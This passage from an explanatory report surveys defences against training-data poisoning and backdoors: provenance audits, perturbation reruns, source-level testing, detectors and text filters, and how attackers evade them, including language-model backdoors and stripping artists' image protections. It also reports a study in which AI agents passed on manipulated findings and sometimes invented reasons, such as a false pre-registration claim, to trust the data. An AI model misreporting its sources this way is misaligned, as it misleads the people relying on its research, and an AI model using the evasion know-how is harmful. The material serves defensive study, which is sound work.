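The record also has to state how the dataset's maker measured the budget. Most of the perturbed datasets that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared capped the change to each value at 8/255. One instead capped the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, at 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, that allows every value to change by about 4.6 levels, or a single value to change from zero to full brightness. For another dataset, the maker changed one pixel per image by as much as necessary, with no limit. A buyer who applies the wrong measure could reject files that match the record or accept files that don't.

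If the vendor supplies the crafting model, the buyer can run it on each original picture and its perturbed copy. Untargeted PGD raises the crafting model's loss, so the copy should have a higher loss than the original. If the loss is lower, the copy may be an unlearnable example instead.

### Rerunning the transformation

A stricter check is to run the declared code on the parent, with the declared seed, settings and crafting model, and compare the result with the delivered copy. The two may differ slightly even if the record is accurate, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

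The order matters because computers round after each step. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store enough digits to represent 100,000,001. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 therefore comes to 0 if a chip works from left to right, and to 1 if it does the subtraction first. A graphics processor splits a long sum into thousands of small calculations, and the order in which it combines their results can vary between runs on the same chip. Many training programs have a setting that fixes the order, but using it usually slows training.

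Because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, a tiny rounding difference can move a pixel up two levels in one run and down two in another. Each run then computes its next gradients from a slightly different image. With a budget of eight levels, the two results can differ by up to 16 levels at some pixels, though most pixels should still match.

The buyer needs a tolerance for differences in pixel values. To set one, the buyer can run the code several times with the declared seed and count how many pixel values agree between runs, then run it with a different seed, and again with a different crafting model. If repeats with the declared seed agree on 99% of values and runs with the wrong seed agree on 60%, a delivered file that agrees on 98% is probably genuine and one that agrees on 61% is not. These runs are best done on the type of chip named in the record.

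Rerunning everything is often practical. Yu and colleagues timed the 250-step PGD attack of Fowl and colleagues at about 68 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor, and at more than eight hours for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A 10-step attack would take roughly a twenty-fifth of the time.

A successful rerun confirms how the vendor made the file, but the method itself may be harmful. Fowl and colleagues' poison would pass this check if its maker declared the code honestly. A vendor could also try many seeds and declare the one that produced the most useful "random" choices. The buyer can prevent this by choosing the seed.

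### Can a classifier guess the label from the change alone?

The parents make another test possible. Subtract each parent from its perturbed copy, keep only the difference δ = *x*′ − *x*, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k\,(w_k\cdot\delta + b_k)$$

Here *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the weights and offset for class *k*. If the classifier does well, the perturbations could serve as a shortcut for any model trained on the copies.

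The case for using this as an audit is inferred from the finding that many harmful perturbations are almost linearly separable by class. The researchers who made the measurement wanted to explain known poisons and did not test whether it could tell a dishonest delivery from an honest one. The calculation is easy but requires the clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who did it for CIFAR-10, noted that an outsider normally couldn't because those images wouldn't be public, but a buyer with a complete provenance record has them.

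Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, ran the test with and without the parents. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 labels a linear network could fit:

| Perturbation | From the difference | From the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.0% |
| Error-minimising | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Error-minimising, built to resist adversarial training | 93.0% | 81.5% |
| Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poison | 86.5% | 57.0% |
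| Autoregressive | 42.1% | 48.1% |

Having the parent images helps most with adversarial poison, which looks almost like clean data without them. Neither version of the test detects autoregressive perturbations, but a small convolutional network can classify them, so it makes sense to try one on the differences between the delivered images and their parents as well. Averaging those differences within each class also helps, because the average will show a pattern that was added to every picture in the class.

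These scores come from the same examples the network trained on, which would mislead an auditor with a small dataset. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels for up to about 3,000 images. It is safer to score the classifier on differences it didn't train on. With ten equally common classes, guessing would then score 10%.

Adversarial data made with no intent to poison can fail this test badly. When the engineer uses PGD to make the tomato-sorting machine more robust, it lowers the first and third readings of every ripe tomato and raises the second and fourth. It does the opposite for unripe tomatoes, so the differences reveal every label. Neural networks behave less regularly, but Yu and colleagues' linear model still fitted more than 90% of untargeted adversarial perturbations. This is probably because the perturbations push the fragile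 features that Ilyas and colleagues described in a direction that depends on the label.

A high score means the copies might act as a shortcut, especially if someone trains on them without their parents. It isn't evidence of malice and doesn't measure how much damage the copies would do. Liu and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial examples from a 20-step PGD attack do not ruin training the way unlearnable examples do, whereas Fowl and colleagues' 250-step attack cut accuracy to 6.25%.

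Across nine kinds of poison, Zhu, Miao and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between how separable the perturbations were and how far they lowered accuracy. All nine poisons were very strong, leaving accuracy between about 10% and 24%, so the result shows only that separability can't rank strong poisons. It doesn't show how well separability distinguishes these poisons from harmless changes.

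### How many records to check by hand

A program cannot tell whether camera 3 was really running at 09:14 or whether the farm agreed to the licence. Someone has to ask, which limits the number of records a buyer can check. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks miss every false one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring that down to 5%, the buyer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

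| False records | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 250 in a billion | About 12 million |

The last row matches the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used to create a working backdoor. At one minute each, 12 million checks would take 200,000 hours, which is more than a century of full-time work for one person. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every false record. If they notice only half, they need twice as many checks.

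If 3,000 checks find no false records, it is unlikely that more than 0.1% of the records are false. In a dataset of a million examples, that could still mean 1,000 false records. Programs should therefore check hashes, distances and label rules for every file, and people should check what a program can't verify.

Sampling from every source can also reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose 1,000 cameras took 1,000 photographs each, and every record from one camera is false. Random sampling needs 2,995 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false record, but checking one photograph from each camera takes 1,000 checks and is certain to find one.

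### Training with and without each source

Provenance records can also help to find poison in files that pass every check so far. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed testing all the data from one source together. The source might be a sensor, a user account or a version of a device's software. Their method works as follows:

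1. Set aside some examples that people have verified.
2. Group the remaining data by source.
3. Train one model on all the groups and another on all but one.
4. Compare the two models on the verified examples.
5. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group.
6. Repeat for the next group.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests individual examples. A single poisoned example may have too little effect to notice, and testing every example means training at least one model for each. Testing examples in groups makes the effect larger and requires far fewer models.

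Baracaldo and colleagues also described a version for buyers with no verified data. It randomly assigns half of each source's examples to training and half to evaluation. When it tests a source, it removes that source's examples from both halves so a poisoner can't help judge their own data.

In a small simulation, 200 genuine examples were mixed with 30 poisoned ones, and a logistic regression model was trained on half of the total. Removing the poison from the training half moved the boundary between the classes from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. Yet measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation half still contained poisoned examples with wrong labels. Removing those too raised measured accuracy to 93%. Without provenance records, nobody would know which evaluation examples to remove.

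The main experiments used support vector machines and the version of the method that relies on verified data. In one experiment, two of the twelve simulated devices sent only poisoned data, which lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The method began to help with 120 verified examples and came close to perfect detection with 280. In another experiment, on handwritten 4s and 0s, 150 verified examples were enough.

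They then varied the share of compromised devices. With 50 examples per device, the average accuracies were:

| Compromised devices | No defence | Improved RONI | Grouping by source | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

When few devices were compromised, grouping by source did slightly worse than no defence, probably because it excluded some uncompromised devices. It helped a lot when 30% or 50% of devices were compromised. But in a separate run with 100 examples per device, it stopped helping once half the devices were compromised. The results are too uneven to give a firm limit on how many compromised devices the method can handle, and the models were tiny by current standards.

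The method assumes that the provenance records are genuine and that the attacker controls only some of the sources. In the experiments, compromised devices sent only poisoned data, but a careful attacker would mix in enough good data to make each source look useful. The method also checks for a drop in overall accuracy, so it would probably miss a backdoor.

An attacker can also weaken this test by spreading the poison over many sources. Suppose the poison lowers accuracy by 20 points in total and the damage divides evenly among the sources. Removing one of two poisoned devices would recover about 10 points, but removing one of 200 poisoned accounts would recover only about 0.1. With 280 verified examples, one extra correct answer raises measured accuracy by 0.36 points, so the test is too coarse to show the smaller improvement. Colluding sources can be even harder to detect, because the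 model still learns the planted pattern from those that remain. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work.

The buyer can respond by grouping the accounts differently, for example by payment details, registration date or network address. If one person opened all 200 accounts in the same week, grouping by registration date puts the poisoned data in one group again. Baracaldo and colleagues suggested combining several such features. They also proposed starting from a model trained only on verified data and adding one source at a time, which they expected to work better when most of the other data is poisoned.

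In an IBM patent application, *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance*, Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues (2020) used provenance to detect poison. Stokes, England and Kane (2021) at Microsoft used provenance records to prevent poisoning instead. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, they proposed cryptographic checks on the training data, the training software and the finished model. These checks don't require training a model for every source, which would be prohibitively expensive for a large language model, but they can't detect poison from a source that the developer has chosen to trust.

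### AI agents as auditors

Reading documentation and comparing datasets takes people a long time, so giving the work to AI agents is natural. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (July 2026), Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether agents could spot manipulated research data. They altered public datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of driverless cars, and added misleading documentation. They then asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to research the topics. This was not data poisoning in the usual sense, because the agents analysed the data and did not train on it, but the agents faced much the same task of deciding whether to trust a downloaded dataset.

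Given no special instructions, the agents reported the false findings without any caveat in 49.6% of 450 runs and flagged a problem in only 6%. Some agents invented reasons to trust the data. One falsely stated that an altered dataset came from a pre-registered study.

Gyevnár and colleagues then ran another 450 trials, split equally between three sets of instructions. One was the ordinary prompt, and another told the agent to behave as a rigorous, sceptical scientist. The third added a provenance audit with five checks:

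- Look for credible papers that use the dataset.
- Look at downloads, stars and other signs of use.
- Calculate simple statistics and look for anomalies.
- Compare the dataset with others on the same topic.
- Consider whether someone may have manipulated it.

| Result | Ordinary prompt | Sceptical scientist | Scientist with audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the altered dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
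| Attack succeeded at least partly | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the audit, no run reported the false findings without a caveat, compared with 16.7% of runs by the sceptical scientist. But agents still used the altered data in two out of five runs and missed the problem in more than one in five. Different agents missed different cases, so counting a dataset as suspect if any of the three flagged it raised detection by another 18.7 percentage points. The audit advised against a genuine dataset in only three cases (2%), each time because of real oddities in the data.

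Comparison with other datasets was the check most closely linked to a high final risk score, followed by statistical anomalies. This shows how the agents weighed their own findings, which may differ from how well each check detects manipulation. Still, comparison has an advantage here because a genuine version of the data was available, which makes the check equivalent to fetching the parent dataset. Signs of popularity are much easier to fake, since three of the four hosting sites in the study count downloads by the dataset's owner.

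All the datasets were tables of numbers, and the attackers did not adapt to the audit. An agent that looks for impossible averages would be unlikely to notice a photograph changed by eight brightness levels. For perturbed images, agents would be more useful running the hash, distance and rerun checks and investigating failures.

### When parents or methods are missing

If the vendor doesn't supply the parent images, the buyer can't calculate the perturbations and has to test the delivered images directly. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, did this for eight kinds of poison on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier fitted 48.0% of clean images, 76.1% of images with adversarial poison and at least 99% of images with five of the other poisons. It fitted 48.8% of images with autoregressive poison, almost the same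 as for clean images. Their figure for adversarial poison is well above the 57.0% that Zhu, Miao and colleagues found, so the result depends on the exact methods used to make the poison and fit the classifier.

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, turned this into a test with a threshold. They trained a linear or two-layer network on the delivered images and treated the set as poisoned if the network fitted more than 70% of the labels. The two-layer network caught all six kinds of poison in their main comparison on three datasets, while the linear one missed some. In a second test, they made every training image much brighter or darker, then measured the trained model's accuracy on held-out images at normal brightness. Accuracy fell below 50% on clean CIFAR-10, because the shift destroys much of the ordinary picture information, but stayed above 97%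 on poisoned images, because the model relied on the perturbations, which survived the shift.

Both tests have limits. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that the brightness test needed about 60% of the data to be poisoned, so it doesn't help against someone who targets one class in ten. Such an attack can still do serious damage. When Zhu, Miao and colleagues perturbed only the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, accuracy on aeroplanes fell from 95.9% to 4% or less, while other classes were unaffected. Strong augmentation, such as random cropping and recolouring, also makes poisoned and clean data look alike to the simple network, so the buyer should turn it off for the test. Some clean datasets are also easy to classify. A linear classifier can tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, so a fixed threshold of 70% would wrongly flag them as poisoned. A similar dataset from a trusted source gives a fairer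 comparison.

Any trial model also needs test data from outside the delivery. When Zhu, Yu and Gao trained a model on one kind of unlearnable example, it scored 99.99% on held-out images from the same poisoned set and 10.02% on clean ones. A buyer who splits the delivery into training and test sets could see a score like the first and approve the dataset.

A vendor may have the parents but refuse to disclose its code or crafting model, perhaps to protect a trade secret. The parents alone are enough for the distance, label and difference tests. For the rerun, an independent auditor could run the code on the vendor's premises and report only whether the files match. The buyer could also send the vendor new photographs to perturb, then test the results, though a dishonest vendor might treat that batch differently.

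If the vendor won't agree to any of this, the simplest solution is to buy the unaltered photographs and perturb them in-house. The buyer then chooses the crafting model, budget and seed, and can renew the perturbations during training. If the vendor can't supply the originals, nobody outside the company can inspect how each picture was changed, so the pictures shouldn't go into a model whose mistakes could hurt someone. For less serious uses, the buyer should at least store them separately so they can all be removed later.

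## Searching the data itself for signs of poisoning

If the records are missing, or the buyer doesn't trust them, someone has to search the examples themselves. Label checks such as confident learning can find some wrong labels, but the labels in clean-label poison are correct. Deciding what to search for is also hard. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the labels. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hats worked as a trigger, but a real photograph could also show a cat in a hat and be correctly labelled "cat".

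Features in ordinary training images can act as triggers even when no attacker put them there. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball" because of what the model learned from the genuine photographs in that class. Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. A detector that flagged every image containing a trigger-like feature would flag these genuine images too.

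Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. Every detector relies on such an assumption, stated or not, and an attacker can look for poison that violates it.

### Poison that stands apart inside the model

The most common assumption is that a trained network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. A representation is the list of numbers the network computes from an input before assigning it a class. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that as a model learns to link a trigger to a label, the representations of examples with the trigger grow more similar to one another and less similar to those of clean examples in the same class.

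*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) uses this to find them:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record each one's representation, *h*.
3. Subtract the class average, *h̄*, from each.
4. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most, using a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition.
5. Score each example by its distance from the average in that direction.
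6. Do the same for the other labels, remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain.

The score of example *j* is

$$s_j = |\langle h_j - \bar h,\, v\rangle|$$

Suppose a class has eight clean pictures and two poisoned ones, and each representation has only two numbers. Four of the clean pictures are at (1, 0) and four at (−1, 0). The result depends on how far the trigger moves the poisoned pictures:

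| | Strong trigger | Weak trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Position of poisoned pictures | (0, 5) | (0, 2) |
| Class average | (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| Total squared variation in first number | 8 | 8 |
| Total squared variation in second number | 40 | 6.4 |
| Direction of most variation | Second number | First number |
| Score of each clean picture | 1 | 1 |
| Score of each poisoned picture | 4 | 0 |

Removing the two highest-scoring pictures removes all the poison if the trigger is strong, but if it is weak, this removes two clean pictures and keeps both poisoned ones.

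Let ε be the share of examples that are poisoned (not the perturbation budget). According to the 2018 paper, the method is reliable when there is a threshold that less than a share ε of the clean examples exceed and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones fall below. A buyer can't check this without already knowing which examples are poisoned.

Other detectors rely on the same assumption but use different calculations. Activation clustering splits each class's representations into two groups and flags the smaller one, so it could flag a few cherry tomatoes among large ones as poison. SPECTRE estimates the average and the normal spread with a method that a few outliers can't easily distort, then rescales each direction by that spread. This would help with the weak trigger above, because the clean pictures all have the same second number and any difference there would stand out.

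*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the approach to models of program code instead of images. All the attacks studied succeeded every time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

### Small triggers and natural ones

Other detectors assume that the trigger is small, since an attacker wants to hide it. They scan a trained model, so a buyer with only a dataset would first have to train one. For each class, the detector searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of other things to that class. If a very small patch is enough, the detector reports a backdoor.

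Natural features can be small too. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) added a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing a junco's eye and beak to images of hummingbirds, and a clean ImageNet model misclassified 78% of them as juncos. They also studied models from a backdoor-detection contest that classified artificial road signs. Two of the signs could be blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol, so a patch resembling one of the symbols changed the model's answer. Up to 40% of the contest's 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

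Planted triggers can also be large. In the same contest, they covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When the researchers set one scanner to search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

EX-RAY tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones by comparing a trigger's features with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the features largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but the share of planted backdoors that the scanner missed rose by up to 30%.

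A natural trigger can still matter to a buyer, since an attacker can use one without touching the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme that ran the contest, makes this point about shortcuts such as linking cows to grass. It also reports that a detector built for one kind of model often fails on another, and describes large language models as an unsolved problem.

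### Poison that doesn't help, and poison that dominates

A detector can avoid assumptions about the trigger's appearance by examining the poison's effect on the model. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a method by Jin and colleagues, assumes that poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples. Source-by-source comparison relies on much the same assumption but needs provenance records. Clean-label poison can break this assumption because its pictures are correctly labeled, so the model may learn something useful from them.

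Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. If *g*(*k*) is the average output on those examples when the training set contains *k* examples with the feature, its strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. For example, a picture of a dog might have a stamped patch and the label "bird". Clean pictures train the model to output "dog", but each of the other stamped pictures pushes it towards "bird". Natural features such as sky or grass have a much weaker effect. The researchers argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to flag the trigger first.

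Their method turns this into a search:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and record their outputs on every example.
2. Use the results to estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the output on every other example.
3. Look for the group of examples that raise one another's outputs most. An exact search would take too long, so the program starts with a random group and swaps examples in and out while this improves the total.
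4. Repeat the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, and score examples by how often they end up in the group.
5. Remove the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrain.

They compared it with four other methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger, so a high figure means that the backdoor no longer works:

| Defence | Wrong labels, 1.5% poison | Wrong labels, 5% poison | Clean-label, 5% poison | Clean-label without perturbations, 10% poison |
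|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.90% | 12.92% | 41.89% | 52.08% |
| Activation clustering | 19.68% | 12.93% | 51.05% | 56.78% |
| SPECTRE | 20.17% | – | 51.18% | 52.27% |
| Spectral signatures | 30.99% | 13.63% | 85.60% | 71.93% |
| Inverse Self-Paced Learning | 86.15% | 85.82% | 86.11% | 71.27% |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 85.06% | 83.13% | 84.79% | 84.66% |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE barely helped against wrong labels. Spectral signatures worked very well in one of these tests and hardly at all in another, so a detector's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will work against another. Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better than the new method in the first three tests and much worse only in the last.

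The new method at first failed with 5% wrong labels, because half the poison was already enough to teach the model the trigger, so one more example made no difference. To fix this, the researchers trained each model on 30% of the data instead of half, and removed 20% of the examples instead of 10%. A real defender wouldn't know how much poison there was, so they wouldn't know to make these changes.

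Removing 10% of CIFAR-10 discards 5,000 images, and if 1.5% of the dataset is poisoned, at least 4,250 of those are clean. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.6 points, which many buyers would accept. But the method ranks examples without deciding whether any are poisoned, so it would also remove 5,000 images from a clean dataset.

The larger obstacle is training the 100,000 models that each experiment needs. Even if each model took only 30 seconds to train, one processor would need about five weeks to search a dataset of 50,000 tiny images.

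### Starting from a few confirmed poisons

A buyer who has already found one or two poisoned examples can look for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a method for this:

1. Train a network on an unrelated dataset so that pictures of the same class have similar representations.
2. Confirm the status of a few examples from the suspect dataset. For CIFAR-10, they used two clean pictures from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones, 22 in all.
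3. Measure how similar every other picture is to each of these 22.
4. Estimate the probability that the picture is poisoned, giving the most similar confirmed examples the most weight.
5. Remove the picture if the estimate is at least 0.5.

The estimate for picture *i* is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between pictures *i* and *j*, *g*ⱼ is 1 if *j* is a confirmed poison and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much more weight closer matches get. With τ = 13, a picture whose similarity is 0.9 to both poisons and 0.7 to all 20 clean pictures gets an estimate of 0.57, so the program removes it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.85, the estimate would be 0.41 and the picture would stay.

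Han and colleagues first tested attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image. Each attack poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and reduced the attacks' success rates, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, to at most 5%. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, 35% to 51% of them clean. Against one of the attacks, a competing method, EPIC, removed about 20,000 images for similar protection. SAGE still lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 5.1 points.

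They also tested four clean-label backdoors. In the last three, the attacker chose which pictures to poison. The table shows how often the trigger worked:

| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% | 46.2% |
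| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% | 34.0% |

FLARE, which looks at all of a network's hidden layers, seems to be the best apart from its ordinary accuracy, which fell to between 46% and 55%, compared with 93% to 95% for SAGE. Activation clustering stopped one backdoor almost completely but had no useful effect on the other three. SAGE weakened all four, but one trigger still worked 46% of the time, which is often enough to be dangerous.

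Finding the first poisoned examples may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that altered pictures but kept their labels. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and a reviewer recognises 14% of the poison, the reviewer has to check about 1,400 examples on average to find two poisoned ones. A buyer with some parent examples could find them much faster by comparing pictures.

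The choice of confirmed clean examples also matters. When the researchers picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed several times as many clean images. They didn't test what happens if a poisoned image is mistakenly included among the clean examples, or if an attacker undermines the method's main assumption by making the poisoned images less alike.

### Datasets that are too easy to learn

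Unlearnable examples usually make up a whole dataset, which makes them easier to detect than a few hundred poisoned pictures. The simple-network test relies on the labels of unlearnable examples being unusually easy to predict.

Zhu, Yu and Gao also proved that this must happen for one kind of perturbation. Suppose an attacker creates one random pattern for each class by raising or lowering every value by ε, then adds it to all the images in that class. For *N* images in *C* classes, with *d* values per image, a linear classifier can fit every label with probability at least

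$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. It becomes useful only for images with more than about 250,000 values, or roughly 290 by 290 pixels in colour. In practice, much smaller images are enough, since a linear classifier built directly from the patterns correctly labelled 49,963 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

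Fainter perturbations can also give themselves away. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 labels a linear model could fit when the researchers varied the budget:

| Perturbation budget | Error-minimising perturbations | Version built to resist adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 46.53% | 46.53% |
| 1/255 | 76.63% | 55.44% |
| 2/255 | 93.15% | 61.29% |
| 4/255 | 99.87% | 69.03% |
| 8/255 | 99.99% | 78.49% |

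With their threshold of 70%, the linear test would miss the resistant version at 4/255. Across all the datasets they tried, it missed six poisoned sets at this threshold, while a two-layer network missed one. Neither raised a false alarm, but they tried only three clean datasets, far too few to estimate the false alarm rate. The test also classifies a dataset as a whole, so it can't identify the perturbed images in a mixture.

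### Finding protected artwork

People building a detector for Glaze or Nightshade have an unusual advantage, because they can download the tools and make as many altered pictures as they need for training. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such pictures to train a network to recognise the perturbations. In their tests, it detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on clean ones.

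LightShed also removes the perturbation. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it suppresses what the picture shows, amplifies the regular pattern left by the tool and produces an estimate of the perturbation, δ̂. It uses the estimate to calculate a detection score, then subtracts it from the picture:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

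A developer may not need a specialised tool to remove protective perturbations. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can remove a wide range of them when given a simple text instruction. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, this worked better than existing specialised attacks.

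Shan and colleagues expected somebody to build a detector for Nightshade, but argued that it would still act as a "do-not-train" filter because developers would leave out the pictures they detected. LightShed weakens that argument, since a developer can use it to clean a picture and train on it anyway. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent. A buyer who wants to respect the artist's wishes can use LightShed's detector and skip the removal step.

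### Filters for text

Developers already filter web text for quality, which can catch crude poison. Perplexity filters remove hard-to-predict text, and quality classifiers remove text that resembles spam or nonsense. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) tested both on poison designed to let a dataset's owner recognise models trained on that dataset. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to make a model learn a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training data.

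The crafted text was an obvious jumble of words. A publicly available quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality, and Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would also catch the samples easily. They didn't report how much ordinary text either filter would remove, and they hadn't tried to disguise the poison. Filters like these might also catch the gibberish in the 250-document experiment, but they would be unlikely to remove fluent technical notes like those used to plant a backdoor in coding agents.

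Screening with a language model can catch well-written poisoned examples if their content is suspicious. Before testing their own attack, Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues found that a language-model judge and a filter for unusually frequent words each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset. When the poison was a set of harmless-looking answers about one country's food, a judge that knew about the attack caught all of them, but the word filter caught none.

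Both filters failed on Phantom Transfer when they were given no inside information about the attack. The word filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of the poisoned examples, but it also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, so a flag was very weak evidence of poisoning. The judge did worse, flagging at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples but 7.8% of the clean dataset.

Detectors based on representations also failed. After applying each one, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on the remaining data and asked it to name its favourites. The table shows how often it named the attack's target:

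| Target | 10% removed at random | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Classifier trained on this poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

The model answered about 50 questions in each case, so differences of ten points may be chance. The classifier in the last column stopped one attack out of four, even though it had trained on labelled poison for these four targets, which a real defender wouldn't have.

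### Ten million false alarms

Even an excellent filter struggles when poison is rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If a share *p* of the documents is poisoned, the chance that a flagged document really is poisoned is

$$\frac{0.99\,p}{0.99\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to a web crawl and to a much smaller purchase:

| | Web crawl | Bought photographs |
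|---|---|---|
| Total examples | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Poisoned | 250 | 1,000 |
| Poisoned and flagged | About 248 | 990 |
| Clean but flagged | About 10 million | 990 |
| Chance that a flag is right | About 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 2 |

At one minute per example, one person could check all 1,980 flagged photographs in about a week, but checking the flagged examples from the web crawl would take about 80 years. For half the flags in the web crawl to be correct, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.000025%, which few tests are large enough to measure. A detector that raises no false alarms on 10,000 clean examples could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 false alarms in a billion examples.

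A developer could delete every flagged document without checking it. This would leave two or three of the 250 poisoned documents, probably too few for a working backdoor, and remove only 1% of the clean text. The main risk is that the deleted text may not be a random sample. Draganov and colleagues' word filter, for example, flagged text because of code-block formatting, so deleting that text could remove a lot of useful programming material.

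Filters tend to make the same mistakes, so running several in a row narrows the search much more slowly than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, three filters with these error rates would leave about 1,000 clean documents and 243 poisoned ones, few enough to read. In practice, an odd but genuine page may set off all three, and fluent poisoned text may get past all three. Provenance records can narrow the search more reliably by showing which documents came from a source that someone has reason to suspect.

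An attacker can also compensate for a filter by adding more poison. If the filter misses 1%, an attacker who plants 25,000 poisoned documents still gets 250 into the training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would need only about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data.

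### When the attacker knows the filter

These calculations assume that every poisoned document has the same chance of getting through, but an attacker who knows the detector can test drafts against it and publish only those that pass. Such an attacker can often defeat the detector in other ways too. Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks that defeat spectral signatures and similar methods by leaving no detectable trace in a model's representations. A detector designed to find small triggers misses large or natural-looking ones.

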